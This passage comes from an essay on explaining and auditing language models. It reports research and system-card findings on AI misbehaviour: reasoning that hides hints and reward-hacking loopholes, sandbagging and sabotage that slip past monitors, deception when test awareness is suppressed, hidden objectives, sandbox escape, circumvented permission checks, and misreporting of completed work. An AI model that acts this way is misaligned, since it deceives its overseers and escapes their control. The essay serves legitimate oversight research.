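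Ribeiro and colleagues mostly had classifiers in mind. In principle, their claim also applies to language models, since anyone who can send a prompt can change it and compare the answers. But several things that were simple for a classifier become difficult for a language model.

### What changes when a model writes text

LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, such as a credit score. If a model instead writes a two-page letter recommending refusal, the analyst has to convert the letter into a number. One option is the share of repeated runs in which the model recommends refusal, and another is how similar each new letter is to the original. These can give opposite results. Deleting an angry complaint from the file might change the letter's tone but not its recommendation, while deleting one line about a missed payment might reverse the recommendation but leave most of the wording unchanged.

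A prompt also has no fixed list of features. The analyst can divide it into tokens, sentences or whole documents, and the explanation depends on the division. Deleting a sentence can leave later sentences referring to nothing, so the model is again responding to inputs that would never occur in real use. The problem is worse with an agent, because much of its input comes from its own earlier actions. If the analyst deletes a line from an email that the agent read at step 3, the agent may open a different file at step 4, and the edited run soon has little in common with the original.

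Cost is another obstacle. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the analyst has to run every version of the prompt many times. If the model recommends refusal about half the time, and the analyst runs each of two versions n times, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

Getting this down to five percentage points takes about 770 runs of each version. Deleting one sentence at a time from a 20-sentence file gives 21 versions, including the original, and takes about 16,000 runs. Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of sentences, which takes about 800 million runs.

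Outsiders can reach many of the most capable models only through an interface that the supplier controls. The supplier can charge for each query, withhold the probabilities of individual words, or replace the model between tests. Model-agnostic methods are attractive here mainly because they can work under these conditions, but the analyst cannot be sure that tests on different days were of the same model.

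### Dividing credit among parts of a prompt

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) follows the 2016 approach closely. It alters parts of a prompt and uses regression to estimate how much each part affects the model's performance.

The simplest way to alter a prompt is to delete one part at a time, but this fails when two parts contain the same information. Suppose two documents in a file both mention an old default. The model recommends refusal in 90% of runs if the prompt includes at least one of them, and in 10% if it includes neither. Deleting one document doesn't change the refusal rate, so each gets a score of zero, although together they raise the rate by 80 percentage points. Shapley values handle this better because they average each document's effect over the orders in which the documents can be added. Whichever document comes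 first adds 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 40.

The guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always produces the same output. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which guarantees still hold when a language model's answers vary, and find that this depends on how the program computes the values. If the program reruns the model each time it needs a figure, it can get different figures for the same set of documents, and the Shapley values may no longer add up to the correct total. Saving and reusing the first figure corrects the total, but the values then describe one particular batch of runs. They also report trade-offs between speed, agreement with the exact values and the number of guarantees that hold.

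*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) goes further and finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The mathematics of dividing a number is unchanged, but there is no convincing reason to represent a long answer by one number rather than another.

Some methods use a second model to reduce computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) attributes a language model's output to individual tokens in the material it was given, using a nearest-neighbour model, for which Shapley values are quick to compute. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate on a language model's prompts and responses. The surrogate then identifies the sentences in a prompt that most influenced a chosen part of the response, without further queries to the language model.

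A bank could screen thousands of letters this way with little computation. But the surrogate can be wrong about any one of them, and if the supplier updates the language model, the surrogate will keep explaining the old model until someone retrains it. For a letter that matters, the bank should delete the sentence the surrogate ranked highest and run the language model again. At 770 runs for each version of the letter, this takes about 1,500 runs instead of 16,000.

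### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Afroogh and colleagues call a model's justification of its own output a "self-explanation." One advantage of a chain of thought over a LIME explanation is that it can be part of the calculation, because the model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem. But the text may not mention everything that influenced the answer.

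Researchers can test this by asking a question, adding a hint to the prompt and asking again. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, the hint probably made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The measure is

$$\Pr(\text{reasoning mentions the hint}\mid\text{hint changed the answer})$$

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

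They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score through a loophole. It learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was solving the problems.

The hint test is model-agnostic, so an outsider can run it on any model whose reasoning the supplier shows, though some suppliers show only a summary.

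A model could answer most of the questions in these tests without writing much down. When a task takes many steps, it is harder for a model to leave an important one out of the text and still succeed. Recent results from OpenAI fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

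Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a similar finding from the company's tests of its new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

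Both companies measured what a model can do, often under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Studying the computation itself

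Some researchers think people can trust large language models only by studying what happens inside them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's parts combine to produce its output. Typically, researchers train a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept. They then trace which features influence which others, and check the result by switching features on or off in the original model.

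In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone without access to the model's internals could have shown that the word "Dallas" affected the answer, but it would have been much harder for them to show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step instead of having memorised the answer to the whole question.

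The same study compared a model's account of its reasoning with its computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to get the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which is valid but was not the method it had used.

These methods also have a faithfulness problem. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and traced the features through a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which is a kind of surrogate. But they could test their conclusions by intervening in the real model. Afroogh and colleagues, who favour this research, accept that an account of a model's internal logic may itself be complex, so it may help an engineer but not a refused applicant.

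By 2026 Anthropic was using such methods in its safety assessments. In tests, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Testing alone would have revealed only the actions. The right fix depends on whether the model was aware, because a model that deletes a file after mistaking it for rubbish needs better information, while one that deletes it despite registering that it shouldn't needs different training.

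Models often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. When researchers suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it behaved more deceptively, and the increase was larger than in other recent models. A good test score can therefore depend partly on the model detecting the test, and a developer who relied only on the score would overestimate how well the model behaves in real use.

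No laboratory can yet use these methods to show that a model is free of harmful tendencies. Researchers find the concepts they think to look for, and they label each feature with their own interpretation of what activates it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that harmful tendencies that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

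Guo and colleagues showed that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction, and they apply this to summaries of a model's internal computations as well. Their result holds for a loan officer estimating whether a borrower will repay, but it does not make internal evidence worthless to an auditor, who wants to know something about the model itself. Two models can give identical answers to every test question and behave differently afterwards, and their internals may differ in a way that reveals this. The answers the auditor has seen do not determine the internal evidence, so it can be useful even to an ideal reasoner.

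### How much access auditors need

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With access to its internals, auditors can use gradients to search for prompts that cause harmful behaviour, which is much faster than trial and error. They can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether it has abilities that its safety training only suppresses. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents that querying the model would not reveal, such as records of the training data and of the developer's own tests.

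An experiment at Anthropic supports them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the concealed aim of scoring well on the automatic scoring system used in its training. They trained it on invented documents about the system's supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the model acted on this information. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered it, and the team that could only query the model did not.

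Only one team in the experiment worked without access, and it lacked both the training data and the model's internals. Searching the data for suspicious documents is a powerful way to find an aim the model learned from them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors more access of some kind than for mechanistic interpretability in particular.

Defenders of outside methods can reply that an audit that needs privileged access depends on the company that grants it. The company can choose the auditor, limit the time and forbid publication. But if a newspaper publishes prompts that make a model discriminate by race, a regulator, a university or a rival company can check the finding by sending the same prompts. ProPublica could not test COMPAS this way because it had the scores but no way to run the model.

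Methods that don't require access to a model's internals also let people compare suppliers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaves more in line with what people intend than other developers' models do, a comparison it could hardly have made by examining its competitors' internals. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that model-agnostic explanations would let people compare different models in the same terms. People can compare language models by running the same tests on each, without computing any explanations.

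Access also comes in degrees. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators a version of a model with its harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Evaluators can learn a lot from the version without it, even if they only send prompts and read answers, because it reveals abilities that the public version would refuse to use. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Anthropic ran most of the tests of this model itself, so outsiders still depend heavily on its honesty and competence.

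How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Repeated prompts can show whether a model gives worse advice to women than to men, and a regulator should not have to wait for permission to examine the model's internals before running that test. But if an auditor is concerned that the model behaves well because it detects the audit, more prompts of the same kind won't show whether this is true. Auditors can make the tests more realistic or monitor the model in real use, and they can use evidence from its internals as a separate check on both.

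### What release decisions rest on

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The reasons quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) do not include an explanation of any single answer. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

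Both faults concern behaviour, and people can check for them by comparing a model's report with a log of its actions, or its actions with its instructions. Testing works here as London and others say it can, although these tests are far more varied than an accuracy score. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a test of ability alone would have supported releasing it.

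The evidence for released models is similar. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites internal and external attempts to break its safeguards, tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also monitors the model after release whenever it uses tools. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show.

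Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, relies on behavioural tests and outside testing, and refers to the August risk report for its judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. That report bases the judgement on a chain of claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undiscovered faults, which the report supports with experience of earlier models and of deliberately corrupted training, an examination of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment.

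Deciding what to do with such evidence still takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's risk ratings are "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data without making clear which result would have crossed a threshold. He nevertheless thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good. Local explanations would not solve this problem, because a threshold concerns how often or how badly a model misbehaves, which a list of influential words does not measure.

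Local explanations of the 2016 kind played no reported part in these decisions. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra does not mention them, and neither do press accounts of why it shelved GPT-6.1. The table of contents in the Fable 5.1 system card has no heading for LIME, SHAP or any similar method. It does have a heading for white-box analyses of the model's internals, which take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages, in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Engineers may use local explanations when debugging, but the companies do not publicly offer them as grounds for trust.

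One reason is that the behaviour that worries developers is rare. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. By the earlier formula for rare errors, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 completions with no cases. Explaining a handful of ordinary answers would almost certainly miss the problem. Once monitoring has caught a case, though, an engineer can delete parts of the prompt one at a time and rerun the model to find what triggered the behaviour.
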